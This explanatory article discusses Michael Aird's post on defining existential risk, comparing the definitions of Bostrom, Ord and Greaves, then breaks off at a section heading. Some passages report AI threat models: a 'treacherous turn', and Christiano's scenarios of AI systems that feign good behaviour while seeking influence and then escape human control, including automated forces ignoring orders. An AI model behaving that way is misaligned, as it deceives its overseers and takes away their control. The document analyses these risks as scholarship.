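# Michael Aird's "Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes" and the definition of existential risk

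## What is the post, and which definitions does it start from?

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* is a short post by the researcher Michael Aird, published on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum on 24 April 2020. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. People on the forum use "existential risk" to mean a risk that humanity will lose nearly everything it could have become, either by dying out or by surviving in a ruined or stunted condition it can never escape. The phrase was about eighteen years old when Aird wrote the post, and he set out to clarify how it was used because writers did not all mean the same thing by it.

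Aird wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, an existential-risk organisation focused on AI strategy, according to LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)*. Aird now leads AI grantmaking at the funder Longview Philanthropy and was previously associate director at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, according to Longview's *Michael Aird* page. Earlier jobs include research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and senior research manager at the think tank Rethink Priorities.

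The post is about how people should use certain terms, given definitions that others had already written. It belongs to a series about *The Precipice*, a book on the risks to humanity's future that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in March 2020. Aird had just finished the book and posted a plan for the series, *A bunch of posts related to The Precipice*, in which "Defining existential risks and existential catastrophes" heads the working titles. The final title replaces "Defining" with "Clarifying", which suits a post that Aird says will "summarise and analyse existing ideas more than proposing new ones". Aird also says that some readers will know much of it already. The post distinguishes risk from catastrophe, and existential catastrophe from similar concepts. Aird calls these distinctions arguably obvious but says they are still often overlooked. A footnote explains that the "correct"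 meaning of a term here is just the useful one, the standard one, or the one that fits the explicit definitions.

### Three definitions

Aird believes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. Ord also credits Bostrom in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, arrived at the term "existential risk" by sorting risks on a grid by scope and intensity. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global, and its intensity is either endurable or terminal, meaning that people cannot endure the damage. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is local and terminal. The box for global, terminal risks contains only an X, which stands for existential risk.

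Bostrom counts some fates other than death as "terminal" for a person, such as a lifetime prison sentence or permanent severe brain injury, because they leave the victim with only a fraction of the life that was possible before. He applies the same idea to humankind as a whole when he defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His definition therefore included outcomes other than extinction from the beginning.

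In Bostrom's scheme, whether a risk is existential depends mostly on whether the damage would be permanent. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be an endurable risk, since humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that endurable risks can still be horrible. He also counts something as a risk if there was some chance of disaster given what people knew at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk, the first that humans made.

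Bostrom later revised the wording. Aird dates the new version to 2012, but *Global Policy* published it in 2013, in Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ...".

Two of the additions matter, "premature" and "desirable". "Premature" is there because extinction is eventually inevitable. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will go extinct at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and that an extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. "Desirable" is there because Bostrom's 2002 definition did not specify what the potential was for, and a species can have the potential to do dreadful things. Bostrom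 did make a value judgement further down in the 2002 paper, where he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, extinction should not count as an existential disaster at all. The later version includes this judgement in the definition itself.

Ord reverses the order, first defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and then an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Unlike Bostrom's definitions, Ord's give the event and the chance of it separate names. They also don't mention extinction, so readers have to infer that it is one way of destroying that potential.

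Ord's definition also drops most of Bostrom's qualifiers, mostly without losing anything important. "Premature" is unnecessary, for example, because extinction after humanity has fulfilled its potential wouldn't destroy any of that potential. But the definition now depends almost entirely on the word "potential", which Ord deliberately doesn't define precisely. This works well in a book for general readers but makes the definition less useful for settling borderline cases.

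### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" and Ord's "humanity" mean mostly the same thing. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we might give rise to. He also thinks that animals and the environment count towards the value of the future, but he gives humans a special place because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and so the only ones who can set out to make the world better. In the later paper, Bostrom says that "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life and has no special tie to the biological species. If our descendants changed so much, through evolution or technology, that they could no longer interbreed with people living now, that need not be a catastrophe.

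Greaves reaches a similar definition by testing simpler ones. If an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, then a future in which *Homo sapiens* slowly evolves into some other flourishing species wrongly counts as one. If it is the extinction of "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", then a future in which a thriving humanity has moved to other planets and left Earth empty wrongly counts too. The best extinction-based definition Greaves can find is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

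The word "sentient" is an addition to Bostrom's phrase, and it makes a difference. If clever machines that felt nothing replaced us, Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist, and Bostrom would have to count the loss under destroyed potential. On Greaves's wording it would be an extinction. (Even then, Greaves allows that it need not be a catastrophe if the machines went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.)

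Aird returned to the question four days later in a follow-up post, *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, and found a case where the two phrases refer to different things. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth millions of years later, that species would be intelligent life originating on Earth, but it would not be descended from us. Aird therefore prefers "humanity or its 'descendants'", and spells out Ord's definition as the destruction of their long-term potential to cause morally valuable outcomes. Aird does not recommend adopting the longer wording, which is clumsier and less moving than Ord's.

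Aird keeps humanity in the definition of existential catastrophe rather than defining it as the loss of the potential for value in the universe. Under that alternative, human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe, because alien civilisations capable of doing good, if they exist, might preserve most of the universe's potential. Keeping humanity in the definition has the odd implication that an existential catastrophe might, in theory, not be very bad if someone else made good use of the resources we left behind. Aird accepts this because such beings are speculative, nobody knows whether they would do good or harm, and other considerations matter far more to practical decisions.

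### Ord's classification

Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have a clear reason to want a category wider than extinction. In a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord points out that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations. Almost everyone who will ever live, and almost everything of value, may be still to come. If that is why extinction would be so bad, nearly all of the loss is the missing future rather than the deaths. A collapse that left some survivors barely subsisting forever would lose nearly the same future, so counting only extinctions would leave out losses of about the same size. Greaves adds that the wider category is useful even to people who doubt that extinction would be bad, for instance because they care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness.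 They are still likely to want a word that covers a permanent totalitarian takeover. The concern doesn't depend on longtermism either, because Ord thinks the immediate effects alone make a strong moral case, as the EA Forum's *The Precipice* notes.

Aird's post reproduces Ord's breakdown of existential catastrophe as a figure. Ord first separates extinction from what he calls failed continuation. Aird, discussing *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), describes failed continuation as cases where humanity does not go extinct but its long-term potential is destroyed in some other way. It divides into unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord distinguishes the three outcomes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

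An asteroid like the one that probably wiped out the dinosaurs might cause human extinction. Bostrom puts that asteroid at 10 to 15 kilometres across.

Ord described a scenario of unrecoverable collapse in a conversation with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. A large catastrophe destroys civilisation and damages the environment so badly that nobody can ever rebuild, and the survivors and all their descendants live as foragers. According to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, the collapse must be both worldwide and irreversible. If people rebuilt after a thousand years, the collapse would have been a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

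Dystopias divide further by how many of the people living in them want them. Ord calls a dystopia undesired if none do, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* has examples of each.

An undesired dystopia can last even if nobody wants it. In a toy example from the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone in a society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing any person who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it continues because the others would kill the first person to stop taking the shocks or refuse to help with the killing.

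The enforced kind is familiar from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In Ord's version, called "a world in chains" in the 2019 talk, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole planet and stays in power indefinitely.

Desired dystopias are the hardest to recognise because most of the people in them approve. Bostrom's example is an economy that gradually hands its work to uploaded minds or AI agents until no one conscious is left. It might be rich and very complex, and its inhabitants might insist that their lives were going well, even though nothing could go well for them. Whether this is a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. On views that prioritise preventing suffering, a world without feeling may not be so bad.

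Aird largely adopts Ord's accounts of collapse and dystopia, and links to a list of further reading on each. The post therefore gives no argument that a worldwide collapse could be permanent or that a regime could last forever. Aird planned a separate piece in the series on Ord's views about civilisational collapse and recovery, and on his own doubts about them.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2002 paper had already divided existential risks differently, into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on but can never develop beyond its present form), "shrieks" (it does develop, but only into a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilisation arises and then gradually loses what we value).

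In the 2013 paper, the classes became human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Bostrom defines them by their relation to technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. In the four classes, respectively, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, survives but never reaches it, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

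Ord sorts by the condition humanity ends up in and Bostrom by how far it got, so the two schemes often put the same scenario in different company:

| Scenario | Ord's class | Bostrom's class (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone this century | Extinction | Human extinction |
| Survivors forage for ever in a ruined environment | Unrecoverable collapse | Permanent stagnation |
| Progress stops for good slightly above today's level | Unrecoverable dystopia, if most of the possible value lay beyond that level | Permanent stagnation |
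| People willingly replace themselves with unfeeling machines at the height of technology | Unrecoverable dystopia (desired) | Flawed realisation |
| A mature, flourishing civilisation wipes itself out early | Extinction | Subsequent ruination |

Ord's vocabulary fits the third row poorly. It is strange to call a comfortable world that never gets any further a dystopia, and Bostrom's "plateauing", a sub-type of permanent stagnation, describes it better. Aird uses Ord's scheme in the main text and mentions plateauing in a footnote, where he remarks that Bostrom's "types of existential risk" are really types of existential catastrophe.

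## Which terms does the post separate, and why does it matter?

### Risk and catastrophe

In his post for Convergence Analysis, Aird distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is an event, from an existential risk, which is the chance that such an event happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already made this distinction in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, where they call the risk "a chance of a terrible event occurring" and the event an "existential catastrophe". But Aird observes that people often use "existential risk" for both, and seldom use "existential catastrophe" at all.

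Aird's example sentence comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried to work out whether preventing the worst outbreaks is good value for money. One of their three models covers research on dangerous pathogens. Using an earlier risk assessment, they estimate that such research has a 0.016% to 0.8% chance per year of leading to a global pandemic. They then assume that each of these pandemics has "only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential risk".

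Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in a footnote to *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that this can be read in two ways. It could mean that one pandemic in ten thousand would cause extinction, or that one in ten thousand would carry some risk of it. (The footnote has "one in ten" in the second reading, apparently by mistake, and Aird quotes the same wording from a later version of the paper.) Rowe and Beard find the second reading implausible because surely any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small.

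Millett and Snyder-Beattie's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. They calculate the cost of saving one year of life as C/(N × L × R), where C is the amount spent, N is the number of events they expect in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. For this model, C is $250 billion, R is 1% and N is between 0.0000016 and 0.00008. L is about 10^16 life-years, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in the next 1.6 million years. The result is between $31 and $1,600 per life-year.

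Since L is the whole future of humanity, every event in N has to be an actual extinction. If each event were only a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss would be a hundred times smaller and a life-year would cost between $3,100 and $160,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own result holds, but a reader who used the "1 in 10,000" in another calculation could easily make a mistake.

Their wording is acceptable English, though. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four established senses of "risk": an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. "Causing an existential risk" makes sense if "risk" means the event. The argument for Aird's rule is that a numerical estimate of "risk" is ambiguous when the word has four senses.

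### Existential catastrophe and extinction

The same biosecurity paper is also unclear about extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's chart of biological threats defines existential risk as the total extinction of humanity, but their 1 in 10,000 figure also covers outbreaks after which civilisation collapses permanently. Their cost formula then counts these outbreaks as extinctions. That may be a fair approximation if a permanent collapse would be nearly as great a loss as extinction, but it is an extra assumption.

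Aird, following Cotton-Barratt and Ord, advises saying "extinction" or "extinction risk" when that is what one means, because "existential risk" is jargon and everyone understands "extinction".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord decide against defining existential catastrophe as extinction, although they like it as a natural place to draw the line, because of cases like the following. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to be able to call the takeover the catastrophe, because most of the damage was done when the regime became permanent, and after that something was bound to wipe people out eventually.

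In a less political example from Greaves, extreme climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Far fewer people would ever live, even if humanity died out no earlier than it otherwise would have.

Mixing the two terms also makes published estimates hard to compare. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a 2022 paper that still uses the phrase "the probability of an existential risk", sets Ord's estimates beside those from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The survey's median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe in the next hundred years are 0.01% and 3%. The paper mentions that Ord's definition is broader. His estimate for natural pandemics is nevertheless lower, so the gap must come from a difference of opinion about pandemics.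 His estimate for engineered pandemics is higher, and the figures alone don't show whether he is more worried than the survey respondents were or is counting more outcomes.

### Global catastrophic risk

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They say that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, as in a major earthquake, would be too little to count. Ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would be enough, even if some region escaped unharmed. They leave the definition vague between those points and see no need yet for an exact cut-off.

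This threshold is far lower than the destruction of humanity's potential. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page notes that wars and plagues have brought death and destruction on a global scale more than once. COVID-19 is a recent case, causing around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' duties to prevent biological disasters. That toll is above Bostrom and Ćirković's upper bound, but the pandemic did not destroy humanity's long-term potential.

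Other writers use different definitions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set the threshold at 100 million deaths, which would exclude COVID-19. A definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" quoted in *For the Good of the Globe* has no minimum death toll, but requires a "sudden" disaster that governments and the private sector cannot control. BrownHairedEevee's *Global catastrophic risks*, an entry copied from the EA Forum's wiki to another forum, calls such a risk "an event that poses a risk of major harm". The term then refers to the event that might cause the harm, rather than to the harm or its probability.

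Aird complains that people call things existential risks when they fall far short of the threshold, and that they use the two terms interchangeably. The first mistake is a large one if one values future lives as Millett and Snyder-Beattie do. They count 50 lost life-years for each death in a disaster short of extinction, so a pandemic that killed 10 million people would mean 500 million lost life-years. Calling that pandemic existential would put it in the same category as extinction, for which their figure is about twenty million times larger.

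The wiki entry also says that global catastrophic risks include existential ones. That might not hold for every existential risk, because Bostrom and Ćirković's examples measure damage in deaths and dollars. Humanity could lose most of its future without a sudden rise in either, even though that loss seems obviously worse than losing 10 million people.

### Catastrophes that are slow or that nobody notices

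Aird thinks an existential catastrophe doesn't need a fairly clear beginning or destruction that people would see. The usual examples have both. He lists an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war followed by nuclear winter, and a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system that has seemed cooperative turns against people once it is powerful enough.

Ord's main concern about climate change is that people alive now might make a later disaster all but certain, not that it would wipe out humanity this century. When he gives a probability for the next hundred years, he therefore means the probability of passing the point of no return in that time, though the deaths could come much later.

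Ord also gives a case with no disaster. If humanity could become far better than it is now, anything that permanently kept it at its present level, such as an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe. Ord admits that it may seem strange to call this a catastrophe, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but may have lost most of the life that was possible.

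Ord's examples of a desired dystopia include a world where people keep committing a serious injustice because they never recognise it, and a world permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion. The people in these worlds might never think that anything had gone wrong.

Greaves rejects the requirement that a catastrophe contain its own harm, in the way that the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami contained the deaths of the people who drowned. The requirement would exclude even standard cases such as extinction and permanent tyranny, because most of what humanity loses through them is spread over the future that would otherwise have followed. Without the requirement, however, an ordinary act could count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that someone helps a stranger across the road, that this slightly changes which people are later born, and that a permanent tyranny follows a century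 later as a result. Greaves finds it a little strange to call helping the stranger an existential catastrophe, though not clearly wrong, and suggests that one could count only losses that follow from an event in a reasonably predictable way.

### How AI might cause a gradual catastrophe

Aird's other example of a catastrophe that doesn't happen at a clear moment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong.

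In the first, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and those goals gradually diverge from what people want. Police forces reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, eventually by suppressing the complaints and hiding their failures. Companies increase their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by reasoning, and they have to leave the corrections to automated trial and error as well. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

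Many people really would be getting richer for a time, so well-informed people would disagree about whether things were going badly. Christiano writes that there might never be a moment when people generally agreed that the world had gone wrong.

There could still be a point of no return. On AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano compared handing work over to AI systems with hiring 100 billion employees. People would eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would not want them to.

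Christiano does not call this an existential catastrophe in his essay, but Aird thinks it would be one. That seems right if the systems' goals turn out to be worth little. But the outcome Christiano describes is less definite. Human values are one force among many, and not an especially strong one, by the time civilisation spreads to the stars. Whether nearly everything has been lost depends on what kind of future the other forces produce.

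Christiano's second scenario is more sudden. Some AI systems seek influence, and behave well only while that helps them get it. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, their failures set off others, and humans never regain control. Christiano adds that people might also lose control without any obvious disaster, for instance if military leaders gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

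Kasirzadeh's paper, which *Philosophical Studies* published in March 2025, makes a related distinction. A "decisive" AI existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover. An "accumulative" one comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until another shock causes a permanent collapse.

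Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use household devices to bring down power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. In Aird's terms, none of them is an existential catastrophe, but together they raise existential risk.

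This matters for the debate over whether AI's present harms and its existential risks are separate subjects. In 2023, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some present harms could be early steps towards an existential catastrophe, and reducing them would also reduce existential risk. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to argue that the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne need a more complicated model of how AI might threaten humanity.

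Kasirzadeh presents Ord as a defender of the decisive view, quoting his description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Aird uses Ord as a source for slow catastrophes. Both can be right if the decisive event is the moment when humanity's potential is lost, even if the causes build up for a century beforehand and the deaths come a century afterwards. Ord's account of climate change fits this reading well, but Christiano's first scenario fits badly because people lose influence gradually, and there may be no single decisive moment.

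The desired dystopia Aird has in mind also differs somewhat from accumulative risk, because it might arrive quickly and never look like a failure to anyone. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario builds up slowly but ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, much like Christiano's second scenario.

### Suffering catastrophes

In July 2020 Aird drew three Venn diagrams of these categories. The first contains only existential catastrophes, divided into extinction and cases where humanity survives. The second adds global catastrophes, as Bostrom and Ćirković define them. All extinctions fall inside both categories, as do many or all permanent collapses, which would involve many deaths and, almost by definition, a ruined economy. A dystopia imposed by a violent takeover of the world would also be a global catastrophe, but other dystopias might not be. A desired dystopia might involve no sudden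 deaths or economic damage, and even a totalitarian regime might come to power with little bloodshed.

Some other definitions of global catastrophe would remove this exception. The biosecurity researcher Jaime Yassif's definition includes anything that could permanently change civilisation's course in a way that undermines its long-term potential, so every existential catastrophe could also be a global one.

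The third diagram adds suffering. Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Aird had not seen the phrase "suffering catastrophe" before, and adopted it to again distinguish the event from the chance of it.

Suffering catastrophes overlap with both of the other categories. A stable worldwide tyranny could keep billions of people in conditions like slavery in every generation. A contented civilisation could spread wild animals to other planets, or create digital minds that suffer, without seeing anything wrong. An AI system that killed everyone and then ran huge numbers of simulations containing beings that suffer would cause both extinction and a suffering catastrophe.

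But not every suffering catastrophe is existential. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on s-risks, gives the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity fulfilling its potential, while someone who gives enough priority to suffering might call anything short of almost eliminating it an existential catastrophe.

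Aird originally used a 2017 definition of s-risks, which required suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". In 2022 Aird added a note that the source now uses the phrase "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering, and called this an improvement. Lukas Gloor, who had worked at the Center, explained in a comment that the old wording could count a galaxy-wide utopia as an s-risk if its inhabitants sometimes had headaches. Many people were put off by the suggestion that such a future should be prevented.

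### Five scenarios

The table applies the four terms to five scenarios, using Bostrom and Ćirković's bounds for global catastrophes.

| Scenario | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Suffering catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 10 million people and the world recovers | No | No | Yes | No |
| An engineered pathogen kills everyone | Yes | Yes on most views, but depends on values | Yes | Not in itself |
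| Civilisation collapses everywhere and never recovers | No | Yes on most views, but depends on values | Yes | Probably not |
| One religion takes permanent hold of the world without bloodshed | No | Depends on values | No | Depends on how believers treat other beings |
| A mostly happy galaxy contains vast suffering | No | Depends on values | No | Yes on the 2017 definition; on the newer one, if the amount is large relative to expected future suffering |

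The answer for extinction and collapse would change for someone who thinks humanity's future would contain more bad than good. Greaves notes that some people hold this view because of what humans do to other species. Aird also mentions, as speculation, that either event might be a suffering catastrophe if there are vast numbers of suffering beings elsewhere in the universe whom humanity could otherwise have helped.

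The religious lock-in is one of Ord's examples of an existential catastrophe, but a believer might see it as fulfilling humanity's potential. Outsiders could also disagree about it, depending on how much of what they value the religion would allow.

Aird's own view of the happy galaxy is not entirely clear. A reader asked why one of the diagrams treats deciding to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as a failure of humanity's potential. Aird replied that a future with astronomical suffering is probably not close to the best possible one, and that locking it in would prevent humanity from ever getting close. By that standard, the galaxy would probably be an existential catastrophe, even though most of it is happy.

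## How much must be lost, and what is humanity's potential?

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the post for Convergence Analysis, Aird points out that a reader could take this to mean all of that potential, and proposes one change, to "the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's long-term potential".

In *The Precipice*, Ord explains that his definition covers nearly complete losses as well as total destruction. His examples are a permanent collapse in which people could still flourish in some very minor ways, and a collapse that leaves a remote chance of recovery. He keeps the threshold vague, but says that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". "The greater part" could mean anything over half, while "very little remains" requires a larger loss, close to Aird's "vast majority".

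Bostrom's definitions are harder to misread in this way, because "drastically curtail" (2002) and "drastic destruction" (2013) both allow for some potential to remain. Aird in effect restores a qualifier that Ord dropped.

A commenter on the post thought that Ord was presumably aiming for brevity and that four more words weren't worth adding. Other details could be spelled out too, and Bostrom's longer definition already spells out some of them. But the commenter agreed that a longer version helps when discussing a particular point. Aird's follow-up post, *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, similarly uses Ord's short definition in the main text and mentions "the vast majority" in a footnote.

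"Vast majority" is still imprecise. Aird later commented that he doubted people's estimates would change much if the threshold were 75% rather than 99%. That is plausible if most of the outcomes people worry about would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, as extinction would.

### Smaller permanent losses

Some events might permanently destroy part of humanity's potential but not most of it. Suppose humanity permanently adopts institutions that make every later century a fifth worse than it could have been. Aird would call this a "non-existential trajectory change" rather than an existential catastrophe.

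A trajectory change is a persistent change in how good the long-term future is. Aird includes both existential catastrophes and smaller lasting changes. He adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important", and losing a fifth of a very long future could easily be worse than any disaster in history.

Other people use "trajectory change" more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, also on the EA Forum, uses it for improvements to the long-term future "through some mechanism other than preventing existential catastrophe". Preventing extinction therefore prevents a trajectory change in Aird's sense, but is not itself a trajectory change in the narrower sense.

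### A small chance of recovery

Aird's wording doesn't address a difference between Ord's two examples of nearly complete loss. People who can flourish only in minor ways can achieve only a small amount of value, while people with a remote chance of recovery might still get everything back. Whether the second group has lost the vast majority of its potential depends on what "potential" means, a question Aird leaves for a later post. A footnote mentions that one could instead use expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

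The papers on this question assess the definitions Aird uses, not the post itself. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote about Bostrom's definition five years before Aird's post. Greaves's 2024 paper in *The Monist* discusses Bostrom's and Ord's definitions and does not cite Aird.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare two totalitarian takeovers. In one, the regime is inescapable and ends with a supervolcano. Bostrom's definition works well for this case, because humanity's potential is permanently lost as soon as the regime takes over.

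In the other scenario, humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear under Bostrom's definition whether this is an existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord find both answers strange. It seems wrong to deny that it is one, because people should try to prevent such a takeover for the same reasons they should try to prevent existential catastrophes. But it is very odd to call it one if humanity later escapes and recovers, since the loss then wasn't permanent.

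Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks, when the takeover greatly reduces it without eliminating it. They define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...", where "value" means whatever we care about. By this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if humanity is later lucky enough to escape, because it makes a good future very unlikely. They say that this definition usually agrees with the one based on potential, and that anyone who talks about "potential" has to make similar assumptions about probabilities.

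### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves considers three things that "potential" could mean.

Humanity's potential could be the value of the best future that is still possible, a reading that Ord mentions in a note. Aird seems to lean this way too, because in his comment about locking in vast nonhuman suffering, he equates destroying humanity's potential with preventing anything close to the best possible future. On this reading, potential can fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and perhaps loses forever a life with the soulmate they would have met there.

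One objection is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity down to the last atom, so the best possible future would be as good as before and extinction wouldn't count as a catastrophe. One could reply that only realistic possibilities matter, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability.

Greaves also objects, using a case like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. A dictatorship takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future remains available because people might overthrow the dictatorship, but Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe.

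In his note, Ord also considers defining humanity's potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This is close to the everyday meaning of "potential", as when a teacher says that a lazy pupil has potential. Greaves objects that many scenarios people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. If everyone under a permanent dictatorship, including the dictators, did what was best, the dictatorship would end.

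That leaves expected value without any assumption of good behaviour. Greaves thinks this is the best way to understand "potential", and that it makes definitions in terms of potential theoretically equivalent to definitions in terms of expected value. Greaves also thinks leaving "potential" out of the official definition would be less confusing. Greaves says the argument for this is not conclusive.

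### The expected-value test

In words, an event is an existential catastrophe if it reduces the expected value of the future by more than a large fraction of what immediate extinction would cost. In symbols, an event C counts if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is value, and p is the set of probabilities of the possible futures. p_C is those probabilities given that C happens, and p_X is those probabilities given that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. α is the threshold. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, which Greaves thinks is appropriate because the concept is vague in the same way.

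Using extinction as the baseline leaves out any value that doesn't depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. It also means the test works only if extinction would be very bad, as Greaves acknowledges. If the future were worse than extinction, the right-hand side would be negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count as an existential catastrophe.

Suppose the future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A dictatorship then takes over, leaving a 1% chance of full recovery and a 99% chance that the future is worth nothing. The expected value falls from 100 to 1, a loss of 99%. This is more than 90%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

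Years later the chance of recovery disappears, perhaps because the last resistance group is gone. The expected value falls from 1 to 0. This loss is small compared with the takeover, but it exceeds the threshold, which is now only 0.9. It therefore counts as a second existential catastrophe, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it should.

| What counts as the loss | The dictatorship takes over | The chance of recovery vanishes |
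|---|---|---|
| Value of the best possible future | Stays at 100: no catastrophe | Falls from 100 to 0: catastrophe |
| Permanent loss of potential | Unclear while recovery is possible | The loss is now permanent, but it is unclear which event was the catastrophe |
| Expected value | Falls from 100 to 1: catastrophe | Falls from 1 to 0: catastrophe |

Expected value is the most useful measure for anyone deciding how hard to resist the takeover, because nearly all of the loss happens then. The drawback is that the number of existential catastrophes becomes a poor guide to the damage. In this example, the takeover did 99 times as much damage as the later event.

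The second catastrophe also depends on the dictatorship being worth almost nothing. If a permanent dictatorship were worth 5 instead of 0, the expected value after the takeover would be 5.95 (a 1% chance of 100 and a 99% chance of 5), and the takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe. But losing the chance of recovery would then reduce the expected value only to 5, a loss of about 16%, which is well below either of Greaves's thresholds.

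The choice of α matters more when recovery is fairly likely. If the dictatorship is worth nothing but people have a 40% chance of overthrowing it, the takeover is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. Aird's "vast majority" fits the higher threshold better.

### Recovery and permanence

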